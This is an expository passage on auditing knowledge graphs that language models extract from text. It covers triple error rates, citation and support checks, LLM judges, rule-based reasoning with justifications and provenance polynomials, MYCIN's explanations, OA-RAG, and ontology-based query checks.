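Much of the spread comes from the definitions. Abolhasani and colleagues examined 64 triples by hand, 32 used in successful fact checks and 32 in failed ones, and judged the subject, relation and object separately. The successful group had eight faulty parts out of 96, namely two subjects, four relations and two objects. If these faults were in eight different triples, 24 of the 32 triples were fully right. If they overlapped as much as possible, 28 were. So 91.7% of parts corresponds to between 75% and 87.5% of whole triples. For the failed group, 80.2% of parts corresponds to between 41% and 72%. (Failed checks were less than a tenth of the total, so a simple average of the groups would make the graph look worse than it is.)

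That audit also counts over-generalisation as a fault. Without it, the fault rate in the successful group falls from 8.3% of parts to 2.1%, close to the 2.4% of triples that Shi and colleagues classed as anomalous. Of all their triples, 1.48% were suggested by the evidence but not stated in it, 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% had a distorted direction or meaning. A dropped "not" would probably belong to the last group, which contains about 16 of the 6,014 triples.

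That figure may be too low, because a language model prepares the evidence from each web page and adds its own summary. If the summary contains a mistake, a triple that repeats it may still count as correct. The figure also covers only the first round of searching. Shi and colleagues report that later rounds corrected many of the errors, and that only seven anomalous triples influenced a search before they were corrected.

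The error rate also depends on how difficult the relations are. Shi and colleagues let the model phrase relations in its own words, whereas Belova and colleagues asked for 28 relations from a medical vocabulary, each with a technical meaning. Qwen3-32B often guessed the meaning from the name. For example, it produced "diabetes – has finding site – urban area", although a finding site is a part of the body. A looser relation such as "is common in" might have been marked correct.

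Finally, some models extract better than others. The pipeline of Abolhasani and colleagues supported 75.1% of the same 375 test statements with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 91.4% with GPT-5. Belova and colleagues found that 79.4% of a sample of 100,000 triples from Grok 4 Fast passed the same check as Qwen3-32B's triples, of which only 40.2% had passed. Error rates therefore depend on the model, ontology and documents, so a hospital cannot assume that a published rate applies to its own graph.

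### What an answer key reveals

In the social registers, recall was generally higher than precision, so wrong triples were a bigger problem than missing ones. Cai and O'Connor classified 280 wrong triples from each of three datasets. In the Denver data, 67% came from small spelling mistakes that created new nodes. In the Tennessee data, the most common error (49%) was connecting a person to the wrong entity from the surrounding text. The model merged two entities into one in 19% of the Denver errors, 18% of the Rhodesian errors, and none of the Tennessee errors.

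Such errors change the shape of a graph as well as its contents. With the weakest language model, Llama 3 8B, one Rhodesian graph had 123% more nodes than the true one, while Claude Sonnet's node counts were within 6% of the true values on all three datasets. When F1 was above 0.92, most properties of the graph were within 8% of their true values on average. But the number of separate pieces was off by 47%, because a few misspelt names are enough to detach people from the main network.

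An answer key for scientific papers is harder to obtain. Acharya and colleagues used a public index in which climate scientists had ticked the climate models, experiments and other items that their papers covered. Only about half of the ticked items appeared in the text of the 139 papers. Of the 1,133 that did, the pipeline found 90.3%, ranging from 97.1% of climate models to 54.5% of coordinated research activities. These figures cover only the names of items. Measuring how many relations between them the pipeline missed would require a complete list of the facts in each paper.

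For drug warnings, missing relations may be more dangerous than incorrect ones. If the graph lacks "clarithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4", the doctor sees no warning and has no citation to check.

### Checking the citations

Acharya and colleagues require the extracting model to return a supporting passage with every triple. A program then searches for that passage in the paper. It failed to find 6.1% to 7.7% of the passages, depending on how close a match they required. When they excluded passages that interpret tables and figures, the failure rate was 0.6% to 1.4%. They attribute much of the difference to the extracting model rendering tables differently from the program that converts papers to text. So a passage that the program cannot find is not necessarily invented.

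A quoted passage may be inaccurate even when the check finds a match for it in the source. The match has to be approximate, partly because the extracting model is told to replace words such as "it" with full names. The strictest threshold in the test was 80% similarity. "Azithromycin does not inhibit CYP3A4" and the same sentence without "not" are about 94% similar on a standard character-based measure, so the misquotation would pass. A later step asks a language model whether the passage supports the triple. If both have lost the "not", they agree, and the triple passes this check too.

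A safer design would use the approximate match only to locate the passage, then store and show the original wording. Qiao and Dick's pipeline comes close to this by attaching the passage itself.

### Facts that came from the model's memory

A triple can also be true but have the wrong source. Belova and colleagues tested for this with two versions of their check. The strict version accepted a triple only if the passage supported it, while the lenient version also accepted general truths that the passage didn't state. Of the well-formed triples in Qwen3-32B's graph, 55.6% passed the strict version and 71.9% passed the lenient one. By the judge's ratings, about one in six was therefore true or plausible but unsupported by its passage. The researchers conclude that the model relies heavily on background knowledge when it builds a graph. For GraphMERT, a much smaller model they trained for the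 task, the figures were 76.9% and 80.2%.

This is suggestive but not conclusive. The judge was Qwen3-32B, the same model that had built the graph, so a "general truth" was whatever that model already treated as true. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the graph from before the clean-up, the score under the lenient version fell from 49.1% to 44.3%, mostly because Gemini more often gave no verdict. Triples from Grok 4 Fast scored almost the same in both versions (79.4% and 79.7%), so the problem may be much smaller with other models.

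When a model draws a triple from its training instead of the source text, the citation is misleading even if the triple is true. For example, a model that learned in training that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 may attach this fact to any sentence in a drug label that mentions both. The citation then suggests that the label supports the triple, even if the sentence doesn't state it. To catch this error, an auditor has to check whether the cited passage states the triple, not only whether the triple is true.

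### From single triples to whole paths

Most interesting conclusions depend on several triples. If each triple is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a path of *k* triples is fully right with probability *p*ᵏ. At 95% accuracy, a path of four triples is fully right with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so nearly one such path in five contains an error.

In practice nobody knows *p* exactly, and an auditor has to estimate it from a sample. Suppose 380 of 400 randomly chosen triples are right. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty:

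(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share (0.95), n is the sample size (400), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 92.4% to 96.7%. For a path of four triples, it becomes roughly 73% to just under 88%. The simpler textbook interval works badly near 100%. If all 400 triples were right, it would have no width, wrongly implying that the whole graph was certain to be correct. Wilson's interval would start at about 99.0%.

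Errors in real extracted graphs are not independent. Belova and colleagues found the same malformed triples in extractions from different passages. Loconte and colleagues map each relation name to the ontology only once, so a wrong mapping recurs wherever that name appears.

Dependence between errors matters less for the path itself than one might expect. If four triples are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right 81% of the time. Dependence can lower that only to 80%, if the errors never coincide, or raise it to as much as 95%, if they always do.

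Dependence between errors reduces the sample's precision more. Suppose the 400 triples come from ten documents, 40 from each, and errors within a document have a correlation of 0.1. Survey statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 82 independent triples. The interval for a single triple then widens to about 88% to 98%. Drawing the triples from as many documents as possible avoids most of this loss.

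Errors can also cluster around one drug even when average accuracy is high. Suppose a graph lists 20 inhibitors of CYP3A4, all correct except azithromycin, and 100 drugs that CYP3A4 metabolises. The rule derives 2,000 warnings, and 95% of them rest on correct triples, but all 100 warnings about azithromycin are false. The repair is easy, because deleting the azithromycin triple removes all 100.

Simulations with random errors do not capture such patterns. When Cai and O'Connor added random wrong links to the true graphs, the links between people and clubs became denser, whereas real extraction errors made them sparser. Adding spurious or misspelt nodes also made them sparser, but the change was more than four times as large as with real errors.

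For the same reason, agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks. In the climate graph, two or more papers support 11.0% of the distinct relations taken from the literature. But the same model read all the papers and could misread a common phrase in the same way each time. Papers also repeat earlier findings, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their graph doesn't distinguish a finding's original source from papers that restate it.

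### Auditing one stage at a time

A random sample of the finished graph gives an error rate, but it doesn't show which step to repair. Acharya and colleagues make that step easier to find by storing the result of every check on every candidate triple. The three checks are whether the ontology permits the types of subject, relation and object, whether the quoted passage occurs in the paper, and whether the passage supports the triple. With the stored results, they could work out what the graph would have contained under any combination of checks, without rerunning the pipeline.

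| Checks applied | Triples kept | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,964 | 94.05% |
| Ontology only | 28,914 | 94.29% |
| Quotation only | 38,386 | 94.38% |
| Support only | 32,436 | 98.86% |
| All three | 23,327 | 98.96% |

Almost all of the gain in correctness comes from the support check. The ontology check removed 11,050 triples, but 93.4% of them were correct statements that the ontology did not allow. For instance, one paper stated that a climate model produces a certain wind variable, while the ontology allows only a component of such a model to produce variables. Extending the ontology could recover such triples. The quotation check has almost no effect on correctness, but without it the final graph would contain 845 triples whose passages nobody could trace.

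Checking costs much less than extraction. For the 2,000 papers, extraction cost about $400 and the support check about $3. The other two checks are ordinary programs that need no language model.

Entity resolution needs a separate audit, because a wrong merge may not show up in any single triple. Abolhasani and colleagues keep a log of every merge or change, much like Qiao and Dick's list of instructions. They inspected by hand 249 of these decisions from a graph of three related technical standards. Eleven had merged different things, and 16 had distorted a description or other attribute. The log omits merges that should have happened but didn't, so they also examined 120 finished entities and found nine missed duplicates.

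A sample of the whole graph may also contain very few of the triples that matter most. If "inhibits" accounts for 1% of a graph, 400 random triples will include about four of them, too few to estimate the relation's error rate. An auditor can instead draw a separate sample for each relation that triggers a warning. To look for errors like the azithromycin one, the auditor can also use the provenance records to list every triple whose source sentence contains "not", "no" or "without", then read those sentences in the original document.

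### When one model judges another

Paying people to read 39,964 triples would be too expensive, so researchers often have a language model judge them. In the climate pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash both performs the support check and scores the final graph. If it wrongly accepts a triple during the check, it may well make the same mistake when scoring. The scoring instructions also allow it to fill in a subject or object missing from the passage using its own knowledge, which can influence the verdict.

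Acharya and colleagues tested the model against three human experts on 1,000 triples taken before any filtering. It agreed with each expert on 95% to 96% of them. High agreement was easy to reach because the great majority of the triples were valid, so even a judge that approved everything would agree with the experts most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. The model's kappa with the experts was 0.64 to 0.70, about the same as the experts' kappa with one another (0.62 to 0.69).

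The experts' judgments also supported the final graph's high score. A majority of the experts accepted 625 of the 631 sampled triples that had passed all three checks, or 99.0%. But the experts also accepted 79% of the sampled triples that the support check had rejected. The model was too strict, and an auditor who samples only the finished graph can't see what it wrongly left out, so auditors should sample the rejected triples as well.

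Other judges have been less consistent. Belova and colleagues asked two models whether the triples in Qwen3-32B's graph were valid uses of the medical relations. Qwen3-32B approved 43.0% and rejected 31.4%, while Gemini approved 66.0%, rejected only 0.3% and answered "maybe" for most of the rest. Qwen3-32B also approved only 53.4% of the triples that the researchers had taken from the established medical vocabulary, so either it was too strict or some of those triples look wrong out of context. Such scores are hard to interpret without a comparison with human judgements.

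Human judges can also miss errors if they see the wrong evidence. Acharya and colleagues gave their experts the triple, the relevant definitions from the ontology and the passage returned by the extracting model. If that passage had already lost its "not", an expert who relied on it would have approved the azithromycin triple as readily as the model did.

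## Deriving conclusions by rules, and the proofs this leaves behind

Once the triples are in the graph, deriving new ones needs no language model. A program called a reasoner applies the rules mechanically, and it can list the statements behind each conclusion. In logical notation, where ∧ means "and", the drug rule is

inhibits(x, e) ∧ metabolises(e, y) → raisesLevelOf(x, y).

A second rule could turn this result into a warning:

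raisesLevelOf(x, y) ∧ canCause(y, muscle damage) → warnAgainst(x, y).

Suppose the graph contains "clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4", "CYP3A4 metabolises simvastatin" and "simvastatin can cause muscle damage".

### Three ways to derive a triple

*Forward chaining* starts from the triples and applies every rule that matches. In the first round, the reasoner derives that clarithromycin raises the level of simvastatin. In the second, it combines this new triple with the one about muscle damage and derives the warning. The third round yields nothing new, so the reasoner stops. The graph now contains every conclusion the rules allow, including many that nobody will ask about.

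*Backward chaining* starts from a question, such as whether to warn against taking clarithromycin with simvastatin. The reasoner finds a rule that could produce this conclusion and turns the rule's conditions into smaller questions. To establish that clarithromycin raises the level of simvastatin, it checks whether clarithromycin inhibits an enzyme that metabolises simvastatin, and finds CYP3A4 in the graph. For azithromycin, the graph correctly has no triple in which it inhibits CYP3A4, so the search fails. Under the open-world reading, this failure means that the answer is unknown.

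*Description-logic inference* also works on general statements about classes. Description logics are the formal languages behind OWL, the W3C's standard language for ontologies. Yang, Chen and Gao (2026), in *OA-RAG*, give a small example:

- Graduate ⊑ Student (every graduate is a student)
- Student ⊑ ∃affiliatedWith.Department (every student is affiliated with some department)

It follows that every graduate is affiliated with some department, even if the graph doesn't name one. The drug rule can also take this form, as inhibits ∘ metabolises ⊑ raisesLevelOf, which means that if A inhibits B and B metabolises C, then A raises the level of C. But a chain like this can't include a dose, so the 20 mg threshold for atorvastatin would need a richer rule language or ordinary program code.

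Richer languages can make reasoning much slower. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2023) summarises the known limits. In the simple EL family, the time needed to check a conclusion grows polynomially with the size of the ontology, but it can grow exponentially in a more expressive relative that allows inverse relations. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with about 375,000 concepts, uses only features that keep checking within polynomial time.

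### Finding a justification

Suppose a pharmacist wants to know why the system concluded that clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels. A list of everything in the graph would be useless. Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, defines a justification as a set of statements M, taken from the ontology O, that meets two conditions. The conclusion follows from M, and it does not follow from any smaller set inside M. (O here includes the triples as well as the general axioms.)

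The simplest way to find one is to remove statements one at a time and put back any that the conclusion needs. Suppose O contains five statements:

- t1: clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4
- t2: CYP3A4 metabolises simvastatin
- t3: clarithromycin raises the level of simvastatin (from a source that states it directly)
- t4: CYP3A4 metabolises atorvastatin
- r: the drug rule

| Statement removed | Does the conclusion still follow? | Decision |
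|---|---|---|
| t3 | Yes, from t1, t2 and r | Leave out |
| t1 | No | Put back |
| t2 | No | Put back |
| r | No | Put back |
| t4 | Yes | Leave out |

The justification is {t1, t2, r}. If the program had removed t1 first, the conclusion would still have followed from t3. The program would then have dropped t2 and r too and returned {t3}. Both justifications are correct, but a pharmacist who sees only the first might delete t1 and be surprised that the conclusion remains.

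This method needs one test per statement, which is a lot for an ontology the size of SNOMED CT. Peñaloza describes a shortcut in which the reasoner records the statements it uses while deriving the conclusion, and the program then applies the removal test only to those.

Listing *all* the justifications can take far longer. A chain of 20 steps, each with two alternative routes of two triples, has only 80 triples but 2²⁰ (1,048,576) justifications for the link from one end to the other. Any algorithm that lists them all needs exponential time, because each added step doubles the number to write out. In EL, even a conclusion with few justifications can be hard, because proving that the list is complete may take more than polynomial time (on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP).

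Real ontologies can be more manageable than the worst case. Peñaloza reports that the program PULi could compute all the justifications for all 5,415,670 conclusions of the basic "every A is a B" kind in SNOMED. Some useful questions don't require the full list. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) presents ways to find the statements that occur in at least one justification, and those that occur in every one, without first listing the justifications. Deleting a statement that occurs in every justification removes the conclusion. The drug example has no such statement, because its justifications, {t1, t2, r} and {t3}, have no statements in common.

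### Provenance polynomials

A polynomial can record all the alternatives at once. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, in *Provenance Semirings*, developed this method for databases in 2007. Each statement gets a symbol. Multiplication joins statements that a derivation uses together, and addition separates alternative derivations. For the conclusion about clarithromycin and simvastatin, the record is

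t1·t2·r + t3.

Replacing each deleted symbol with 0 and the others with 1 shows whether the conclusion survives a deletion. Deleting t1 gives 0·1·1 + 1 = 1, so the conclusion still follows. Deleting t3 as well gives 0·1·1 + 0 = 0, so it no longer does.

The rule has its own symbol because someone may accept both triples and still object to the rule. Bourgaux and colleagues point out that databases usually treat rules as part of the query and don't annotate them. Their version for description logics annotates general axioms as well as facts.

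The same polynomial can answer other questions if multiplication and addition take on other meanings. The values in this table are invented.

| Question | Values of t1, t2, r, t3 | Meaning of · and + | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations are there? | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Multiply, add | 2 |
| How strong is the best derivation? | 0.95, 0.9, 1, 0.6 | Multiply, take the larger | 0.855 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | public, public, public, secret | Take the stricter, take the looser | public |

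The second result is a confidence score, not the probability that the conclusion is true. If the values were probabilities and the two derivations were independent, the chance that at least one is sound would be 1 − 0.145 × 0.4, or about 94%. The derivations may not be independent, for example if one drug label supplied both t1 and t3. Bourgaux and colleagues note that no choice of the two operations on numbers from 0 to 1 handles probabilities directly. One difficulty is that the same statement may occur twice. A triple that is 95% likely to be right is still 95% likely to be right when it is used twice, but multiplication gives about 90%. The polynomial shows which symbols recur, so a separate calculation can account for the repetition.

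Justifications and these polynomials both assume that adding a statement never removes a conclusion, an assumption that fails under the closed-world reading. Suppose a rule recommends azithromycin unless the graph records that the drug inhibits CYP3A4. The recommendation then depends partly on the absence of a triple, which a list of the statements present can't show. A complete explanation would also have to report which triples the reasoner looked for and didn't find.

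### Faithful to the graph

A justification is faithful by construction, in the sense that anyone can give the reasoner only t1, t2 and r, run it again and get the same conclusion. The explanations that Rudin criticised instead use a second model to imitate the first.

The removal method finds a set of statements that is enough for the conclusion, but the reasoner may have used a different set. For example, the method might return {t3} when the reasoner used t1, t2 and r. A trace recorded during the derivation avoids this mismatch, and a full polynomial includes both derivations. For a pharmacist who wants to know what to correct, the polynomial is probably more useful than a trace of one run.

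The proof accurately reflects the graph even where the graph is wrong, so the false triple about azithromycin leads to an equally valid proof. A proof also does not justify the rules it uses, which caused problems for the first well-known system to explain its conclusions this way.

### MYCIN and the missing reasons

MYCIN was a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It used backward chaining and prompted the doctor when it needed a fact. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the doctor could type WHY instead of answering.

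In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, it displayed Rule 037 and the conditions it had already established about the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN displayed the rule that needed this classification to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see where an established fact came from. For the staining result, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the earlier question.

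These explanations were faithful in the same way as a recorded trace, because MYCIN kept a tree of the goals it had pursued and the rules that had succeeded or failed, and translated the relevant rules into English. But William Clancey found the explanations inadequate when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. He published his analysis in 1983, and an edited version appears as the chapter *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

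One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when the infection is likely to kill the child. Clancey called this missing justification *support*. It's hard to supply in full, since each causal step can be explained by a further one, down to the chemistry of how the drug binds. Physicians themselves often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct.

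The rules also left out *strategy*. MYCIN might ask about alcoholism before steroids, but only because it tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them. Elsewhere the order was deliberate, but the rules didn't show that. For example, the rule about alcoholic patients first checked that the patient was over 17, so that MYCIN would not ask about a child's drinking, but nothing in the rule distinguished this check from the medical criteria.

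The third gap was *structure*, the categories that organise the subject. MYCIN's knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Its numbers were also less transparent than they looked. Clancey explains that a value such as 0.8 could combine the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider the disease when choosing a treatment.

Clancey and a colleague reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which separated strategy from medical content. This took many hours with the rules' original authors, who had to help work out what the clauses were for.

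### How much of this applies to modern ontologies

Ontologies now supply most of the structure that was missing. Class hierarchies are designed to record facts such as *E. coli* being a bacterium, and labelled relations distinguish "causes" from "is a part of". The order in which axioms are entered doesn't affect the conclusions that follow from them. Strategy still matters in choosing which questions to put to the ontology, and in current systems a language model often makes that choice.

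Most of the gap in support remains. An OWL ontology can include plain-language definitions and comments, called annotations, and an author could use one to explain the 20 mg threshold. But Yang and colleagues note that reasoners ignore annotations. A pharmacist could read the explanation, but the reasoner would apply the threshold in the same way if the explanation were wrong or missing.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey still defends the distinction between strategy, structure and support, but no longer treats support as objective proof of a rule. Clancey would now call it a *design rationale*, a record of what was wrong with an earlier version and why someone changed it. This suggests that an ontology should keep the history of disputes about a rule as well as its medical explanation.

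### OA-RAG

Yang and colleagues' system, OA-RAG, lets a language model query an ontology for which a reasoner has already worked out the conclusions. The model first tries to answer the question by itself. It then queries the ontology, where it can retrieve a concept's full entry, search for concepts that meet certain conditions, or test a single statement. A test returns either "entailed" or "not entailed", and the prompt includes a warning that "not entailed" doesn't mean false.

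With its final answer, the model cites the evidence it relied on and gives one of four grounding levels:

- *Entailed*: the answer follows from the evidence by strict logic.
- *Supported*: the answer is a reasonable inference, perhaps with help from the model's parametric knowledge.
- *Related*: the evidence is relevant but not sufficient.
- *Unrelated*: the evidence has no bearing on the answer.

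The word "entailed" therefore has two meanings in this system. A reasoner computes it as a test result, but the language model chooses it as a label for an answer, and no program checks that choice. The instructions allow the model to use the label when the evidence is an explicit sentence in an annotation, which the reasoner never used.

Yang and colleagues built 1,500 questions from three ontologies, covering genes, food and clinical terms. Some were multiple choice, and others asked the model to find concepts that satisfy several conditions. In a second version, they moved many of the relations out of the axioms and into the written definitions, where the reasoner could not use them. They also used 6,781 questions from existing medical benchmarks. These are the results with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

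| Questions | Model's first answer | OA-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Relations in axioms, multiple choice | 63.6% | 79.9% |
| Relations in axioms, open | 9.2% | 62.0% |
| Relations in text, multiple choice | 63.9% | 73.7% |
| Relations in text, open | 9.4% | 23.2% |
| Medical benchmarks | 84.7% | 84.9% |

The reasoner helps most on questions whose answers follow logically from the ontology, as expected, because the researchers generated those questions from it. When the relations were in text, a simpler agent that searched the ontology's text did better on the open questions (32.9%). On the medical benchmarks, consulting the ontology barely changed accuracy.

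The grounding levels are more promising. On the medical questions, 94.9% of the answers labelled "entailed" were correct, compared with 82.1% of those labelled "supported" and 72.1% of the rest. A doctor could use the labels to decide which answers to check first. But this pattern doesn't show that the labels describe the logic correctly, because the model may be more likely to claim entailment on easy questions.

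In one published example of this difficulty, a patient developed liver damage after a blood transfusion and an operation under an inhaled anaesthetic. The model first attributed the damage to the transfusion. It then looked up "halothane hepatitis", found that the ontology gives the anaesthetic halothane as the cause, and switched to the correct answer, an adverse effect of the anaesthetic. The ontology entails that halothane causes halothane hepatitis, but it doesn't entail that this patient had the disease, which was the model's own conclusion.

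The model also chooses what to look up, so Clancey's point about strategy applies here too. Across both models tested and both versions of the ontology questions, OA-RAG retrieved all the necessary evidence for 61.7% of the multiple-choice questions but only 23.6% of the open ones. A reader can inspect every query it sent but can't see why it didn't send one that would have helped.

### Chemistry by fixed rules

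The system in *A Task-Centric Ontology and Deterministic Domain Rules as a Verifiable Core* does all its chemistry with explicit procedures. It solves school problems on topics such as electron shells and oxidation states, and stores a short trace with each answer. It matched the reference answer on 296 of 300 problems. General rules handled 269 problems and got 266 right. For the other 31, the system used solutions the developer had written for those particular tasks, and 30 were right. The system labels each answer with the method used, so a reader can tell whether it came from a general rule or a task-specific solution.

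These numbers are weak evidence of how the system would perform on new problems, because the developer used the same 300 to design it. They also do not show that rules are more accurate than a language model. A file of answers from a language model matched all 300, but the developer had not kept the model's version or prompts and so did not treat this as a fair comparison.

The better argument for the rules is that the developer could easily diagnose the four errors. One problem was about electrons in an atom's outer level, but the rule counted those in every level. Another involved putting certain metals in order, but the rule used a general score for how metallic an element is. Each diagnosis identified a specific piece of code to repair. The automatic validation had caught none of the four errors because it checked only the form of an answer, such as whether a selected option existed.

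Most of these rules are Python functions outside the ontology, which has only four classes and about 1,029 triples. A chemistry teacher could read the traces but might need a programmer to check the rules. The system also can't yet accept freely worded questions. The paper proposes using a language model to translate them into a fixed format, but doesn't test one. In another of the four errors, a rule looked for elements with three outer electrons when the problem asked which elements reach a stable shell of eight by losing three. A language model could make the same mistake when translating a question, and the trace would then show a correct solution to a different problem.

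## Using the ontology as an automatic check

A reasoner uses an ontology's axioms to derive new triples, but a checker can use them to reject triples. Given the mistyped triple "clarithromycin inhibits simvastatin", a reasoner infers that simvastatin is an enzyme, while a checker reports that the graph doesn't list it as one. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026), which defines the standard terms for such axioms, lets the application choose between these uses.

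The same tests work on queries. Language models often answer questions about a graph by writing a query in SPARQL, the W3C's query language for RDF. A wrong query can run without error and return a plausible answer, so some developers test queries against the ontology before running them.

### From axioms to tests

| Axiom | In the drug ontology | What the checker reports |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Whatever inhibits something is a drug | A subject of "inhibits" that the graph doesn't list as a drug |
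| Range | Whatever a drug inhibits is an enzyme | An object of "inhibits" that the graph doesn't list as an enzyme |
| Disjointness | Nothing is both a drug and an enzyme | Anything that the graph lists as both |
| Declaration | "Inhibits" is a relation and Drug is a class | Any relation or class missing from the ontology |

The domain, range and declaration tests rely on the closed-world reading, so they can reject good data. Suppose the graph contains "clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4", but nobody has recorded that CYP3A4 is an enzyme. Under the open-world reading, a reasoner would add the missing type, whereas the range test reports a violation. Listing something as both a drug and an enzyme, however, contradicts the ontology under either reading.

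Running the reasoner first would remove this false alarm, but it would also make the range test useless, because the reasoner would infer from the mistyped triple that simvastatin is an Enzyme too.

The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) lets people write tests separately from the axioms used for inference. A *shape* describes what data about a kind of thing should look like. *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), W3C's draft revision of the 2017 standard, opens with an example shape for people. A person may have at most one social security number, in the right format. Anything the person works for must be listed as a company, and no other properties are allowed.

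A shape can also require a value to be present. For example, a hospital could require at least one source for every drug interaction. If an interaction has no recorded source, an OWL reasoner given the axiom that every interaction has one infers that an unnamed source exists, whereas a SHACL validator checking the corresponding shape reports that the source is missing. The report can include the node, the property, the offending value, a message and a severity level, so a person can see which constraint failed and dispute it.

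Car (2025) announced for the working group that version 1.2 adds constraints on statements about triples. These constraints could require a source sentence for every "inhibits" triple, but a validator still couldn't check whether the sentence supports the triple.

### Checking a query

Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, describe the Ontology-based Query Check, which they developed at the software company data.world. It treats the pattern in a query as a small graph. In their insurance example, the relation "sold by agent" leads from a policy to an agent, but a language model writes it the wrong way round. The program replaces the unknowns in the query with placeholders, which gives two ordinary triples:

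- agent-1 – sold by agent – policy-1
- agent-1 – is a – Agent

The domain axiom requires agent-1 to be a policy, but the query makes it an agent. The program describes this conflict in an English sentence and sends the sentence to the model with the faulty query. If the query still fails after three repairs, the system answers that it doesn't know.

Six of the eight rules test the pattern in this way. Some of these compare two triples, for example when one subject has two relations with different domains. The other two rules reject queries that return machine identifiers instead of readable names, and they accounted for 30% of the rule violations.

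With GPT-4, the share of accurate answers rose from 42.9% to 72.6%. Of the rest, 8% were "don't know" and 19.4% were wrong. The starting figure is probably too low, because it counts only correct queries that passed the check at the first attempt. In Allemang and Sequeda's earlier study, the same prompt without any check scored 54.2%, which suggests a gain of about 18 points. They don't report how many correct queries the check flagged.

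### Three questions about Dublin

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measured both the errors that such checks catch and the correct answers they flag. It illustrates the possibilities with a small invented ontology in which only people have birth dates, no person is a city, and "birthplace" links a person to a place. The data list Dublin as a city.

| Question | What the query requests | Result of the check |
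|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Caught: a city can't have a birth date |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | False alarm: the data use "population", but the ontology doesn't declare it |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Missed: every type fits |

The first query would return nothing, so a system could detect the problem without an ontology. The third would return a list of real people.

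### The test on UniProt

In the main experiment, seven language models answered 210 test questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins. Each model tried every question three times, which gave 4,410 answers. Of these, 3,383 contained a query that the checks could test. The researchers generated the questions from templates, each with a query that gives the correct answer. They registered their main comparisons before running any test question.

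The researchers compared three kinds of ontology. The curated one is the ontology that UniProt publishes. A program produced the data-derived one by recording which classes each relation connects in the data, ignoring patterns that occur fewer than five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the third from a summary of the same data. For some versions, the researchers masked the names in the summary to make it harder for the model to recall UniProt's own ontology. Each version Claude wrote cost less than a dollar.

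They also made faulty queries by altering correct ones. In some, they invented an identifier or swapped a term for one of another type. In others, they changed the meaning but kept the form, for instance by replacing a minimum with a maximum.

| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Artificial faults caught | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
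| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Model-written, names masked (three versions) | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55.2–56.4% | 1.2–1.3% |
| Model-written, names visible (three versions) | 6.7–43.4% | 3.2–24.3% | 54.5–69.6% | 1.2–29.4% |
| No ontology: flag any empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |

About 15.5% of the models' checked answers were wrong. In 1,000 such answers, the curated check would flag about 29 of the 155 wrong ones and 142 of the 845 correct ones. Only 17% of the answers it flagged would be wrong, compared with 15.5% if it flagged answers at random, and chance could explain the difference. About 30% of the answers flagged by the data-derived check would be wrong, but it would catch only about 13 of the 155 wrong answers.

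Results on the artificial faults overstate how well all the checks worked on real answers. Most of the altered queries returned nothing, but nearly all the models' wrong answers came from queries that returned something. Flagging empty results caught more faults than any single ontology did and raised no false alarms.

Two features of the design also favour the data-derived ontology. It comes from the same graph as the answers, so it can't flag a pattern that occurs at least five times there. The researchers used its map of classes and relations to generate the type swaps. The data-derived ontology caught 22 percentage points more of these swaps than the curated ontology, but the advantage came from swaps between terms far apart on that map. For closer terms, the study didn't establish a difference.

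A data-derived ontology has a further weakness when a language model extracted the graph from text. If the model had produced five triples in which one drug inhibits another, the pattern would count as normal, whereas a curated ontology could still reject it.

### Why correct answers failed

Two annotators examined 32 correct answers that curated checks had flagged, eight from each of four public graphs. They agreed that 17 of the flags involved a term missing from the ontology and that 11 came from a closed-world reading. They disagreed about the cause of the other four.

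Missing terms can affect many answers. The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four relations that Rhea's data use between 15,032 and 90,295 times each, so a declaration test flags every correct query that uses one of them. For the seven models on UniProt, requiring declarations raised the share of correct answers flagged from 8.8% to 16.8% and the share of wrong answers caught from 8.0% to 18.9%. This made it more useful than the domain and range tests, whose flags were no more accurate than random ones. The disjointness axioms caught nothing that the other tests had missed.

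UniProt's ontology also contradicts its data. It declares that one property holds decimal numbers, but all 139 of that property's values are integers. It allows five other properties only one value each, yet some entries have two. None of the false alarms in the audit came from these contradictions, but anyone who tests the data against these axioms will find violations.

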